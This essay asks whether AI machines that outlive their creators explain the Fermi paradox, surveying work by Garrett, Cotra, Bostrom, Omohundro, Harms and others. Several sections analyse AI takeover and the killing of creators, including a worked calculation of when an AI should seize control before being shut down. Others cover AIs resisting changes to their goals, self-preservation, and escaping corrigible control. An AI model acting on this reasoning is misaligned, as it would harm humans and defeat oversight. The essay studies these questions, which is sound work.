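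Today's type of AI may also be poorly suited to physical work. Ellery (2025) argues in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that language models suit the human social world better than the physical one, because they don't learn by sensing and moving. Cotra sees the growing use of robots that learn by imitation and practice as a way round this.

Whether machines become self-sufficient in 10 years or 50 matters a great deal to humans, but it hardly affects why we see no signs of other civilisations, because both periods are very short compared with the Galaxy's history. The 10 to 20% chance in Lee's forecast that machines never become self-sufficient could help explain the absence, provided that the reason applies to other species as well.

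### Garrett's early end

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks civilisations may develop superhuman AI while they still live on one planet, where a single disaster can end them. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computation and information, while settling other planets is slow because it is limited by energy and materials. He suggests that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years.

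Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. He takes the product of the three astronomical factors to be about 0.1 and, on optimistic assumptions, the product of the three factors for life, intelligence and technology to be another 0.1. The number of civilisations sending out radio signals at any one time is then about 0.01 times their lifetime in years. For lifetimes of 100 to 200 years, this gives one or two in the Galaxy, which fits with radio searches having found nothing.

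However, the same assumptions mean that a new civilisation appears every hundred years, or about a hundred million over ten billion years. Their short lifetimes explain why we don't detect their radio signals, but any machines they left behind could still be spreading. Garrett's argument therefore works only if almost all of those machines fail too.

Garrett describes two possible outcomes for the AI. While AI is still fairly limited, rival groups may put it in charge of weapons, and it may set off a nuclear war that destroys both the biological civilisation and the artificial one. He finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligent AI would need its creators, and suggests that it might eliminate them with an engineered virus. He also writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of any such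 civilisation as further evidence of a filter, but doesn't explain what would stop a superintelligence that had survived its creators.

His own comparison of speeds suggests one possible explanation. If intelligence improves faster than spaceflight because it faces fewer physical limits, it may also improve faster than mines, robots and chip factories. An AI could then be clever enough to destroy its creators long before it had the industry to keep running without them.

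### Ivliev's later threshold

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, puts the decisive step after superintelligence, at the point where a civilisation has industry off its home planet that can maintain and extend itself. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint, lists six capabilities that a civilisation needs to reach this threshold:

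- AI that can plan and manage long operations without constant supervision
- robots that can build, maintain and scavenge, and to some extent repair themselves
- the use of local ice, metals and soil
- the manufacture of at least some critical parts off the planet, including parts for computers
- computers and archives that run for centuries on local energy
- probes with a meaningful chance of reaching nearby stars

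Humanity is at an early stage on this scale. It has space stations, planetary probes and prototypes for using local materials, but nothing it has sent into space can repair or copy itself without supplies from Earth. Ivliev estimates that the threshold is roughly 50 to 200 years away, but he stresses that this is only a rule of thumb. He argues that civilisations past the threshold would find expansion rational, so he thinks the filter probably comes before it.

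Under Ivliev's threshold, a species could build superintelligence and still leave no visible trace in space. But his fourth capability requires making only "at least some" critical parts, and the last few per cent are the difficult ones to make. He says that full self-replication isn't necessary, and that partial copying would be enough if combined with local repair, scavenging, spare modules and new launches from established bases.

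A home industry that could make chips should be able to equip a probe for every nearby target system. Ivliev estimates that there are about 10,000 such systems within 100 light years, so sending a probe to each, at one a year, would take 10,000 years.

Going further is harder because the probes run out of chips. If a probe sets out with enough spare chips for three copies of itself, it can build three new probes, but they will have no spare chips for copies of their own. The chain then ends unless a base along the way can make chips. Partial copying can therefore continue only if some bases have full closure.

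Ellery notes that self-replicating probes continue to spread as long as they replicate faster than they fail. If each probe builds two copies, and each copy has a 45% chance of surviving to do the same, a probe leaves 0.9 successors on average. At that rate, a thousand probes would be down to about five after 50 generations.

### War damage and seeds that are too heavy

A war that ruins the biosphere needn't stop the machines, because they don't need crops or breathable air. They do need power stations, mines and chip factories, which are all good targets. If bombs destroy the only plant that makes some essential machine, the remaining machines lose full closure even if most of their industry still works. Their numbers could also fall even if they can still make every part. If 10% of the machines fail each year and the remaining factories can replace only half of those, the total halves about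 every 14 years.

A very capable AI with a safe source of power might take centuries to rebuild, but that delay would hardly matter on the timescale of colonising a galaxy. In Garrett's scenario, however, the war comes before AI is superintelligent, when it probably couldn't redesign damaged industry to work without the missing parts. War is therefore one of the more believable ways for both the AI and its creators to die out.

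The machines might also run well at home but be unable to send their industry anywhere else, because the smallest self-supporting version is too heavy. The NASA team was unsure of the minimum size, so this remains possible. *Feasibility* gives 100 tons as a trial value for a lunar seed, partly because NASA expected to be able to launch that much, and calls its figures crude estimates. Ivliev's example of an interstellar probe weighs ten kilograms, one ten-thousandth of that.

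Energy requirements alone are unlikely to prevent the launch of a large seed. At 1% of light speed, a 100-ton seed has about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in six hours, based on Ellery's figure of 20 trillion watts for present consumption. A million-ton seed has about seven years' worth. Real engines would need considerably more, especially to slow down on arrival, but an industry that had spread around its own star could have far more energy than we do. It could also send the seed more slowly, since a tenth of the speed takes a hundredth of the energy.

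The machines only have to ship a seed that can grow into a self-sufficient industry. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) roughly estimates the mass and time needed to start a self-sustaining industry on the Moon, and concludes that the launch costs could be quite low. The Moon is an easier case than another star, because Earth can send whatever the designers forgot. An interstellar seed must be designed without mistakes or carry enough equipment to recover from them. The first successful seed could therefore be very hard to build, but once one works, its builders can send the same design to every suitable system.

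### Whether an AI would wait until it was ready

Cotra argues in *Self-sufficient AI* that an AI planning to remove its creators has a reason to become self-sufficient first, because AIs that killed everyone while they still needed people would also destroy themselves. If she is right, a deliberate extermination should normally leave working machines behind.

The argument is stronger for extermination than for takeover. An AI might rush to take control because it expected its operators to shut it down. Suppose it has a 50% chance of surviving alone if it kills everyone today. In a year the chance would be 90%, but there is a 50% chance it will be shut down before then, so waiting gives it only a 45% chance. Acting now is slightly better for the AI, though half of such attempts end with both humanity and the AI dead. But as Cotra notes, AI systems could also take over and keep people for essential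 physical work. An AI that can do this does not need to take that risk, because it can finish building its industry before it harms the people it depends on.

The AI could still misjudge when it was ready to do without people. The knowledge that Lee describes is hard to list because nobody has written it down, and a store of spare parts can hide a missing supplier for years. The AI could test itself by running a factory without people, but the factory might still depend on people at a mine or in a repair crew elsewhere. A careful AI would run larger tests and keep some people alive in case it had missed something. The ordering argument therefore assumes that the AI is capable and cautious, and that it cares whether it survives.

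A natural pandemic, a war between states or an AI's mistake, by contrast, could kill off a species at any time, and whether its machines kept running would depend on how much of the work they were already doing. If a species has a 1% chance of accidental extinction each year, the chance that it dies before its machines are ready is about 10% if they need ten years, as Cotra expects, and 39% if they need Lee's figure of 50. These percentages don't account for damage to the machines themselves. A plague would leave the factories standing, but a nuclear war could destroy even machines that were ready.

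## Whether an AI would want to spread

An AI that can run without its creators may still never leave its home star system. It would launch spacecraft only if doing so served one of its goals, and it could work for millions of years without needing another star.

### Why most goals favour expansion

People who expect AIs to expand usually think they would do so because it helps them achieve other goals, not because they enjoy exploring. Expansion would then be an instrumental goal rather than a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies.

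The website Self-Aware Systems (2016) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to play good chess. More resources would help it play better, and copies of itself would play more chess, so it should try to get both. It should also resist any change to its goal, because it would then play less chess. Even this AI could have a reason to expand into space, since other stars have energy and material that could go into more computers and more copies.

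The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this pattern instrumental convergence. He concluded that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence with no serious rivals to colonise space in every direction, until the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. Bostrom thought this was true even of an AI that cared only about its home planet, because it could use distant material to build defences for the planet and computers to work out how best to run it. The gains might be small, but a single successful self-copying probe would be enough to start collecting them.

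In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017), the physicist Jay Olson wrote that even if advanced aliens tend to live like monks, accidents in which they design a superintelligence carelessly are "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe". Olson takes his account of AI goals from Omohundro and Bostrom, so his conclusion is no firmer than theirs. If it is right, the creators' own lack of ambition wouldn't be enough to prevent an expansion that astronomers could observe.

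The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to test Bostrom's claim on agents with randomly selected desires. He found that such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. Neither tendency settles whether such agents would launch probes. Launching probes could leave less to chance, by protecting against a disaster at home, or more, because the AI can't control what its distant copies do.

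All these arguments concern an AI that plans far ahead in pursuit of a goal. Olson describes a typical superintelligence as having a model of itself, a model of the world and only one aim, which is to maximise a numerical measure of success. The machines that a dead species leaves behind may not be like this. Software that schedules deliveries to a factory could keep doing so for as long as the factory lasts and never plan to expand into space. An AI might also have habits that worked during its training instead of one overriding goal, and that training may not have involved interstellar travel.

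### What a launch would cost

An AI would be less likely to expand if doing so used up much of what it had. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a civilisation already spread across many stars could start colonising the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. In their scheme, one planetary system has enough of both to send a probe directly to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would copy itself on arrival, and the copies would spread to the galaxy's stars.

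Ivliev gives figures for a more modest programme. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, or about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. He compares this with a few hours' output from a square kilometre of solar collectors in space. That is slightly optimistic, because the collectors would take about nine hours to receive that much energy as sunlight, and real ones would waste much of it. But humanity uses that much energy in roughly two seconds.

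| Launch at 1% of light speed | Kinetic energy (joules) | Time humanity now takes to use as much |
|---|---|---|
| One 10 kg probe | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 2 seconds |
| One 10 kg probe to each of 10,000 systems | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 hours |
| One 100-ton seed | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 hours |
| One 100-ton seed to each of 10,000 systems | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 7 years |

Even with engines and braking added, an AI that had spread around its own star could probably afford the heavier seeds.

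Time could be a bigger obstacle for an impatient AI. A probe at 1% of light speed takes 400 years to reach a star four light years away. If an AI discounts the future at 5% a year, so that it values 105 units of energy next year the same as 100 now, a gain 400 years from now is worth about one 300-millionth of the same gain today. But a star like the Sun gives out about 3 × 10²⁰ times as much energy in a year as Ivliev's probe needs for its journey. The AI would therefore still value the expected gain more than the energy spent on the probe if it expected to use even a billionth of one year's output. A whole year's output would be worth less than that energy only if the discount rate were above roughly 12%. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might not develop a technology.

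### Whether a backup is worth having

An AI with no use for more energy might still want to spread to protect itself against disaster. Ivliev argues that sending probes as backups is rational when pV > c, where p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe at home would wipe out or reset the civilisation, V is the value the civilisation places on its own survival and heritage, and c is the share of its energy budget that the programme would use. Because c is tiny, he thinks almost any p and V would satisfy this condition.

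The two sides can't be compared directly because the left is an amount of value, or an amount per billion years, while the right is a fraction with no units. To compare them, we need to choose a period and let P be the chance of a catastrophe during it, q the chance that a backup works, and B the value that the civilisation would get from spending its whole energy budget on other things. If V is now the value of what the backup would save, the condition becomes PqV > cB.

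The correction only slightly weakens Ivliev's conclusion. Suppose that V and B are equal, the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and a backup has a 10% chance of working. The left side is then 0.1% of V. Launching one of Ivliev's probes every year would take about a seven-billionth of the energy of a civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts, so the backup is worth about seven million times as much as the energy it uses.

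However, Ivliev's condition leaves out the harm probes might do. A copy could change its goals, build up its own industry and come back as an enemy. In the same example, if the probes have more than a 0.1% chance of destroying everything the AI values, they do more harm than good, however few resources they take. Ivliev proposes limiting how often probes can copy themselves, checking them locally and keeping the power to shut each one down. But a shutdown order takes a century to reach a base 100 light years away, and it works only if the base obeys. Bostrom's reasons for restraint also include the danger that a technology could destabilise the AI itself.

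A distant copy also may not count as survival. Bostrom suggests that, for software that can copy itself, preserving a particular machine may matter less than ensuring that something with the same goals carries on. Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems (2013) notes that having copies makes losing any one of them less serious, but that each copy would usually still protect itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

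An AI that wants as much chess as possible to be played, no matter where, loses little if its home is destroyed while a faithful copy keeps playing elsewhere. An AI that wants to preserve one particular city gets nothing from a copy 50 light years away unless the copy can help, and at 1% of light speed that help would take 5,000 years to arrive. An AI that values only its own continued running gets nothing from a copy, so it could care a great deal about surviving and still have no reason to make one.

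### Goals that other stars don't help with

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that intelligent machines may not be expansionist. Natural selection rewards organisms that compete and survive, but they argued that it won't shape the evolution of machines, which therefore need not be aggressive. But the chess-playing AI has a reason to gather resources without any inherited urge to do so. Natural selection might also start again among copies that differ from one another. Rees and Livio are right that an intelligent machine need not expand, but this can explain why we see no sign of alien machines only if almost none of them expand.

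The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed a related idea in a 2026 Russian article on AI rationality and the Fermi paradox. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become too complex for their members to steer, so they hand more decisions to AI. The AI then drops galactic expansion if the reasons for it were mainly prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts that a rational AI might cancel crewed voyages and monuments, but he argues that what is rational depends on the agent's goals. An AI that wants to preserve knowledge or study living planets could still send archives and instruments. Popov's idea therefore explains the absence of galactic empires better than the absence of small probes.

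An AI with a goal it can finish might still go on collecting resources indefinitely to check that it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be absolutely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it checks again. If each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, twenty rounds leave one part in 10²⁰ of the original doubt, and more checking would still help very slightly.

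Bostrom says an AI would use extra resources to keep checking its work only if doing so had no relevant downside for it. Even a very small downside would be enough to stop it. If launching a probe had a one in a billion chance of leading to the loss of the paperclips, the AI would do better to stay home once its doubt had fallen below one in a billion, which takes nine rounds of checks. An AI whose designers told it to stop when it was 99.9% sure would finish sooner. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that an AI whose goal was to use as few resources as possible would directly limit its own growth.

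Many ordinary tasks have an end, so limited goals may be common. Some limited goals still require upkeep for a long time. An AI that had to keep 32 paperclips safe forever would eventually have to move them, because a star like the Sun lasts only about ten billion years. Even so, it could have stayed at its home star for most of the Galaxy's history.

An AI could also be satisfied without spreading by wireheading, which means taking control of the signal that measures its success and setting it to the maximum. Omohundro expects almost all systems to protect this measurement from corruption. An AI that wants to play good chess, for example, gains nothing from a false score, since its chess doesn't improve. But if training has produced an AI that values the signal itself, a false score would satisfy it.

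A wireheaded AI may still need resources to keep its power on, replace worn-out parts and stop anyone from resetting its reward signal, which could be a motive for killing its creators. Whether it needs other stars depends on how the signal works. If the signal is a number with no upper limit, the AI can always use more memory to store a bigger one, and may expand for that reason. If the signal has a maximum and the AI cares only about the present moment, it won't maintain itself and will eventually break down.

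An intermediate case is a wireheaded AI that wants to keep its signal at the maximum for as long as possible. It would have reason to build defences around its home, and perhaps outposts to warn of danger from further away. It would have less reason to send out self-copying colonies, because a copy's signal would be of no use to the original AI unless it counted the copy as itself, and the copies might one day attack it.

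### Turning inward, or waiting for the cold

The futurist John Smart proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, instead of spreading out. Denser computers can communicate internally with less delay, whereas a signal takes a year to cross a computer one light year wide. Ivliev replies that an AI can concentrate its thinking at home and still send out backups, since a single disaster could destroy everything kept in one place. He claims that an AI would put everything into computing at home only if it faced no risk there or did not value the long term. That is too strong, because an AI might also stay at home for fear of its own copies. A second computer around another star could also be useful for work that doesn't require constant communication.

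Another possibility is that advanced civilisations are waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and is getting colder as the universe expands. At a tenth of today's temperature, the same energy could erase ten times as many bits. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that civilisations that want to do as much computing as possible might therefore lie dormant until the far future. They called this aestivation, after the summer sleep of some animals.

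Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. Waiting helps only if a computer has to release the disorder from its erased bits into the cold background of space. The universe today contains plenty of matter that is still far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead, one bit for each bit erased, whatever the background temperature.

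Even if waiting did help, a patient AI would have reasons to expand first. Stars are using up their fuel now, and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible in the far future would do well to secure resources before going dormant, and to leave something to guard them. Aestivation, as this dormancy is called, therefore better explains why machines would be inactive than why they would never have spread.

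### When more is no longer worth having

In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) suggests that advanced AIs have little to gain from whole galaxies. He defines diminishing returns strictly, as benefits that eventually grow more slowly than any root (square, cube and so on) of the resources used. The logarithm is the usual example. If an AI's benefit is the logarithm of the number of stars it has, going from one star to ten is worth as much as going from ten billion to a hundred billion.

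Diminishing returns like these would discourage an AI that had to spend resources on each star separately, but a single self-copying probe could in principle bring it the whole Galaxy. Going from one star to a hundred billion is eleven tenfold increases, so it is worth eleven times as much as going from one star to ten, while launching the probe uses a tiny fraction of one star's output. Diminishing returns would therefore stop an AI from spreading only if the benefits levelled off completely or the probes were dangerous.

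Vallstrom's evidence also comes mostly from people, whose satisfaction with life tends to rise with the logarithm of their income, so each extra dollar adds less. But an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible may value the trillionth as much as the first.

Diminishing returns matter more for backups. If each backup has an independent chance p of lasting, the chance that at least one of n backups lasts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Vallstrom uses this formula to show how little each extra backup adds. With p at 50%, the chance is 99.9% for ten backups and 99.9999% for twenty. A few dozen bases around nearby stars would give an AI about as much protection as it could use. Ivliev has each probe produce two or three more until there are between a million and a billion bases. An AI that only wanted backups would have no reason to build so many, so it could leave home and still never come near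 the Solar System.

Vallstrom's other argument is that evolution favours agents that cooperate, especially as they become richer and safer, and that AIs will face the same pressure. But an AI that has outlived its creators may have no one to cooperate with, and taking over lifeless planets wouldn't wrong anybody. Vallstrom also points out that nobody has turned the Solar System into paperclips. That fits his theory, but it would be equally true if no other AIs existed.

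*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) argues that rapid growth may destroy civilisations that attempt it. It cites human societies that collapsed after using up their resources, such as Easter Island, and others that lasted without growing quickly. A civilisation in space might likewise expand slowly or collapse, and we might not see it in either case.

Exponential growth certainly can't continue indefinitely. An AI that started by using the full output of one star and increased its consumption by 1% a year would need the output of a hundred billion stars after about 2,500 years. In that time, even a probe travelling at light speed would have covered only a fortieth of the Galaxy's width.

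Machines can cross the Galaxy without growing exponentially. Vallstrom notes that only the colonies at the edge have empty systems to move into, so growth slows to a rate that depends on the size of the frontier. The frontier can still advance at a steady speed. In Vallstrom's simulated plan, probes that travel at a tenth of light speed and start near the centre fill the Galaxy in about 500,000 years. Machines would fail to cross the Galaxy in five billion years only if they averaged less than one five-light-year step every 250,000 years or stopped for some other reason.

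A collapse might not permanently stop machines from spreading either. Haqq-Misra and Baum note that some human populations survive a collapse in smaller numbers, and a few surviving machines could start again if they could still make everything they need to copy themselves. They also accept that a slow-growing civilisation could explore with small, long-lived probes. The need to grow sustainably may therefore limit how much a civilisation builds without stopping it from sending probes.

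### Hiding from rivals

An AI might stay quiet out of fear. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the "dark forest" idea, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. No civilisation can be sure what another intends, and a weak one may suddenly become strong. Each therefore has a reason to hide and to destroy any other it finds.

Naudé presents this as a game in which Earth can broadcast a signal or keep silent. An alien civilisation that hears the signal can reply, ignore it or attack. If the aliens attack, Earth loses everything and they gain some safety from a possible future enemy. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides, so Earth should keep silent. But if a friendly reply were worth something, or if an attack could fail and provoke revenge, the best choice would depend on the odds.

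The same fear could stop an AI from launching probes, since someone who found one might trace it back. But staying at home isn't a reliable way to hide, because a living planet can be detected by the oxygen in its atmosphere, possibly for billions of years before anyone there builds a radio. Naudé also quotes Miller and Felton's argument that even a peaceful species should expect that some distant planet may produce conquerors, so colonising its own neighbourhood could be sensible self-defence.

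Olson models two civilisations that expand at the same speed, each keeping the galaxies it reaches first. Suppose the second starts when it sees the first beginning to expand three billion light years away. By his formula, if both spread at half the speed of light, the second ends up with about 35% of the volume it could have had alone. At nine-tenths of light speed it gets only about 6%, because the first has already spread a long way by the time the second sees it. An AI that wants as many resources as possible therefore has a strong reason to start early.

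An AI that fears rivals could hide or expand faster. Bostrom accepts that the possible existence of other powerful superintelligences complicates his argument in ways nobody fully understands. He adds that an AI might suspect it is living in a simulation run by another superintelligence, which could change its plans unpredictably. Such caution might keep some AIs from spreading, but the same uncertainty makes it unlikely that all of them would decide the same way.

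### AIs that kill and stay at home

It may seem odd for an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators to have no interest in expanding. A commenter on Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016) said that AI could explain the lack of visible alien civilisations only if it killed its creators efficiently, failed to spread, and did both nearly every time. The commenter saw no good argument for any of these conditions.

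But an AI could kill people without having a general aggressiveness that would also make it expand. An AI whose goal is to keep one power station running for a thousand years might kill everyone who could switch it off. Once they are dead, the nearest possible threat may be light years away, and sending out self-copying probes could create new threats. Bostrom's argument about home defences still applies to such an AI, but a few warning stations around its own star might be enough.

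An AI can also cause deaths without having any aims of its own. In the kind of war that Garrett describes, the AI may only have followed orders, and we can infer very little from that about what it would do afterwards. If the creators die out because of a pandemic or falling birth rates, the AI hasn't killed anyone, so the objection doesn't apply.

Raiden suggests that the AI might also destroy itself. Its goals might contradict one another, change whenever it examines them, or stop making sense as it learns more about the world. Most AIs like this would crash before they could do much. A few might become powerful enough to destroy their civilisation and then themselves.

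One reader objected that such an AI might first build simple self-copying probes, which would carry on because they were too simple to have the same crisis. Raiden answered that an increasingly unstable AI would probably wreck itself before it could build them, and that probes capable of colonising the universe would need enough intelligence to fail in the same way. The disagreement is unresolved because nobody knows how much intelligence a self-copying probe needs. If fairly simple machines can colonise the universe, a brief period of competence would be enough for an AI to start an expansion.

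The objection has some force as a matter of probability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all capable AIs have goals that lead them to expand. Those AIs kill their creators half the time, because people are in their way, while the others do so 5% of the time. Among the AIs that have killed their creators, about 91% would be expansionist.

If the creators die from a cause unrelated to the AI's goals, only 34% of the remaining AIs are expansionist, because those most likely to kill their creators have often done so already. An AI that outlives its creators without killing them is therefore more likely to stay at home than one that killed them. But if ten civilisations ended that way and their AIs' goals were independent of one another, the chance that none of the AIs was expansionist would still be only about 1.5%.

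## What becomes of a goal when the creators it refers to are dead

An AI whose goal is to play chess can carry on after its creators die, because the game doesn't involve them. But people usually build machines to do something for somebody, so many machines will have goals that refer to their creators. If the creators die out, some of those goals become impossible, while others remain as achievable as before.

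Suppose a species sends out a fleet of self-copying machines to prepare worlds for settlers. The machines thicken the air, melt the ice and build towns. Before any settlers leave, a plague kills the whole species. The fleet is self-sufficient and carries the species' genomes. What it does next depends on its orders.

| The fleet's order | How it depends on the creators | After the extinction | What decides it |
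|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many worlds habitable as possible | Not at all | Goes on | Whether the order sets a limit |
| Make life good for our settlers | Their welfare | Goes on, revives them or stops | How it scores an empty world |
| Prepare a world whenever we ask | Their instructions | Waits | What it does about silence |
| Make sure our species survives | Their existence | Revives them or stops | Whether people grown from genomes count |
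| Keep our enemies off these worlds | Their enemies | Goes on or stops | Who counts as an enemy |

If the builders trained the fleet instead of giving it a written order, its goal is whatever the training produced. That goal could be harder to predict, because few builders would think to train a machine for a world in which they were all dead.

### Goals that leave the creators out

A fleet whose goal is to make as many worlds as possible habitable for its creators can keep pursuing that goal after they die out. It needs only a record of what air they breathed and what temperatures they could stand, and it has both in memory. Each finished world counts as a success whether or not anyone moves in, so the fleet keeps preparing empty worlds for as long as it can reach new ones.

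A goal of mapping the Galaxy may depend on the creators even though it seems not to, because a map is usually made for someone. If a probe's task at each star is complete once it has sent its report, it can move on to the next one. If it has to wait until someone confirms that the report arrived, it may keep sending the same report until it breaks down. Ordinary computer networks use such confirmations to make sure that messages arrive, so an engineer could easily include one without considering what would happen if nobody was left to reply.

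### Serving people who no longer exist

Once the settlers are dead, the effect of a goal to make their lives good depends on how the builders measured a good life. If the fleet has to maximise the settlers' total happiness, that total is now zero, and the fleet can raise it by growing new settlers from the stored genomes. If it has to minimise their suffering, suffering is already zero, so the fleet has nothing left to do and a reason not to revive anybody. If it has to maximise their average happiness, calculating the average means dividing zero by zero, and the fleet's behaviour depends on how its programmers handled that error.

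If the order covers only the people who were alive at launch, the fleet can't use the genomes to fulfil it. A genome can produce a new member of the species, but it can't bring back a particular person, just as one identical twin can't replace the other.

But the fleet can't be certain that all its creators are dead. Let p be the chance that some are still alive. If nothing the fleet does matters when they are all dead, the expected value of any action is p times its value if some are alive. Reducing p from one to one in a million divides every action's expected value by a million, but doesn't change which action is best. A fleet with no other goal would therefore go on serving people who almost certainly don't exist. It would stop only if it also counted the downsides of its work, and these outweighed p times the benefit.

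An AI whose goal is to serve any surviving creators might not need to keep spreading. Anyone still alive is probably in a shelter on the home planet or on a ship nearby, so the fleet might do best to turn back and search. It could search for a very long time without colonising another star.

### A mandate to keep the species alive

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (De Visscher, 2020) describes a proposal much like the settler fleet. A species sends out a self-replicating AI to find planets and make them habitable, with a mandate to maximise the species' chance of survival. De Visscher expects the AI to protect itself, become more intelligent and spread quickly, because doing so would help it carry out the mandate.

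De Visscher ran two versions of the Drake equation 100,000 times, one for biological civilisations and one for AIs, choosing each factor at random from a range. AI was the dominant intelligence in the Galaxy in 48% of cases, biological intelligence was dominant in 16%, and the rest had neither. These figures depend heavily on assumptions, such as De Visscher's decision to count AI as dominant wherever it existed because it would spread faster.

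De Visscher also assumes the lifetimes, with medians of 1,000 years for a living civilisation and a million years for an AI. If we draw one lifetime of each kind independently from the assumed ranges, the AI's is longer about 75% of the time. Most of these AIs would therefore outlive the species they were supposed to keep alive, but De Visscher doesn't consider what they would do then.

If the AI cannot bring the species back, the species' chance of survival is zero whatever the AI does. The mandate then gives the AI no reason to do anything, even to protect itself. But De Visscher allows that the AI may also develop objectives nobody planned. If it has come to value its own survival as an end in itself, it can keep spreading without the mandate.

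If the AI has stored genomes and its mandate covers people grown from them, it needs artificial wombs and machines that can raise the first children without any adults. If each revived colony has a 10% chance of lasting, there is still a 12% chance that twenty independent attempts all fail, so the AI has a reason to keep trying on new worlds. Even after one colony succeeds, spreading to other stars would make the species safer. A settler fleet with this mandate would therefore probably expand, with living settlers following if the revival worked.

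### Obeying a principal who has died

In AI safety, an AI's principal is the person or group it answers to. A corrigible AI helps its principal correct it, including by changing it or switching it off. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*, the AI safety researcher Max Harms describes corrigible agents as "robustly operating to keep their human principal driving the situation". His 2024 essay series, *Corrigibility as Singular Target*, proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal.

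One of the essays describes what an imaginary AI called Cora does if its principal dies unexpectedly. Cora tries to leave a note explaining that it no longer has a principal, in case it is wrong about the death. It finishes any order it was already carrying out and then shuts itself down. It does the same if the principal has been missing without explanation for a long time. If the principal has named a successor, Cora obeys the successor instead.

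A settler fleet that behaved like Cora would stall, but the rule about finishing orders could keep it going. An order to prepare worlds in general, unlike an order to prepare one particular world, has no end, so a fleet that had to complete it before shutting down would never shut down. Harms probably wouldn't want an AI to read the rule that way. When Cora's principal tells it to draw cats, it decides against building a factory to draw more of them, and after a few hours it asks whether it should go on. It is also reluctant to make copies of itself. A fleet this cautious would most likely finish the worlds it had started and then go dormant.

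The creators might tell the fleet to presume them dead after 1,000 years without a message. At the pace Tipler assumed for his fast probes, the frontier would advance another 25 light years in that time, a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's width, and then stop. But if the creators knew they were dying, they might name another AI as their successor. The fleet would then obey that AI, and could keep expanding if the AI told it to.

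Harms (2024), in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, asks whether a team can be a principal, why today's instruction should override yesterday's, and whether an AI should give any weight to an instruction it expects to receive later. All three questions matter after an extinction. If the principal is the whole species, one survivor might be enough to keep the fleet working. If nobody is left, no new instruction can replace the last one. And if future instructions count, a fleet that can revive its creators might start preparing for the instructions it expects them to give once revived.

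An AI that cares about being corrected could also have a reason to revive its principal. In another of the stories, Cora removes a rusty nail from a garage wall because an injured or dead principal couldn't correct Cora. An AI that tried to maximise its principal's power over it might therefore gather resources to bring a dead principal back. Cora shuts down instead because Harms imagines it as cautious as well as obedient.

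Harms later found that his proposed formula for this kind of obedience would reward an AI for escaping control and ruining the universe, and he advised people to discard it. His essays describe how a corrigible AI should behave, but nobody yet knows how to build one reliably. If most species eventually learned how, and all of them made their machines shut down when their creators died, that could be a common reason for machines to stall. But the same would have to be true of nearly every species, including any that ordered its machines to make as many habitable worlds as possible.

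### When the idea of a creator stops making sense

A machine may also lose track of what its goal refers to. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states it uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may have no clear meaning. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it no longer has an obvious way to tell how well it is doing.

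The creators' death alone doesn't cause a crisis of this kind, because the fleet can represent a world with no settlers and its goal can assign that world a score. The crisis comes if the fleet's model changes so much that it no longer contains a clear concept of a settler. For example, the fleet might start to describe living things as patterns of information, and be unable to tell whether a person grown from a genome, or a computer simulation of one, counts as a settler under its order. With its creators dead, it couldn't ask them what they meant.

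De Blanc suggests translating the old goal into the new model. The agent matches each state in the new model with the old states that behave most like it, meaning that they produce similar observations and respond similarly to the same actions. It then gives each new state x the score of its match, U(φ(x)), where U is the old scoring rule and φ maps new states to old ones. When x matches several old states with different probabilities, the agent averages their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

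To find φ, the agent also needs a second mapping, from the old model to the new one. It looks for the pair of mappings that lets each model predict the other's results as accurately as possible. De Blanc calculates the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

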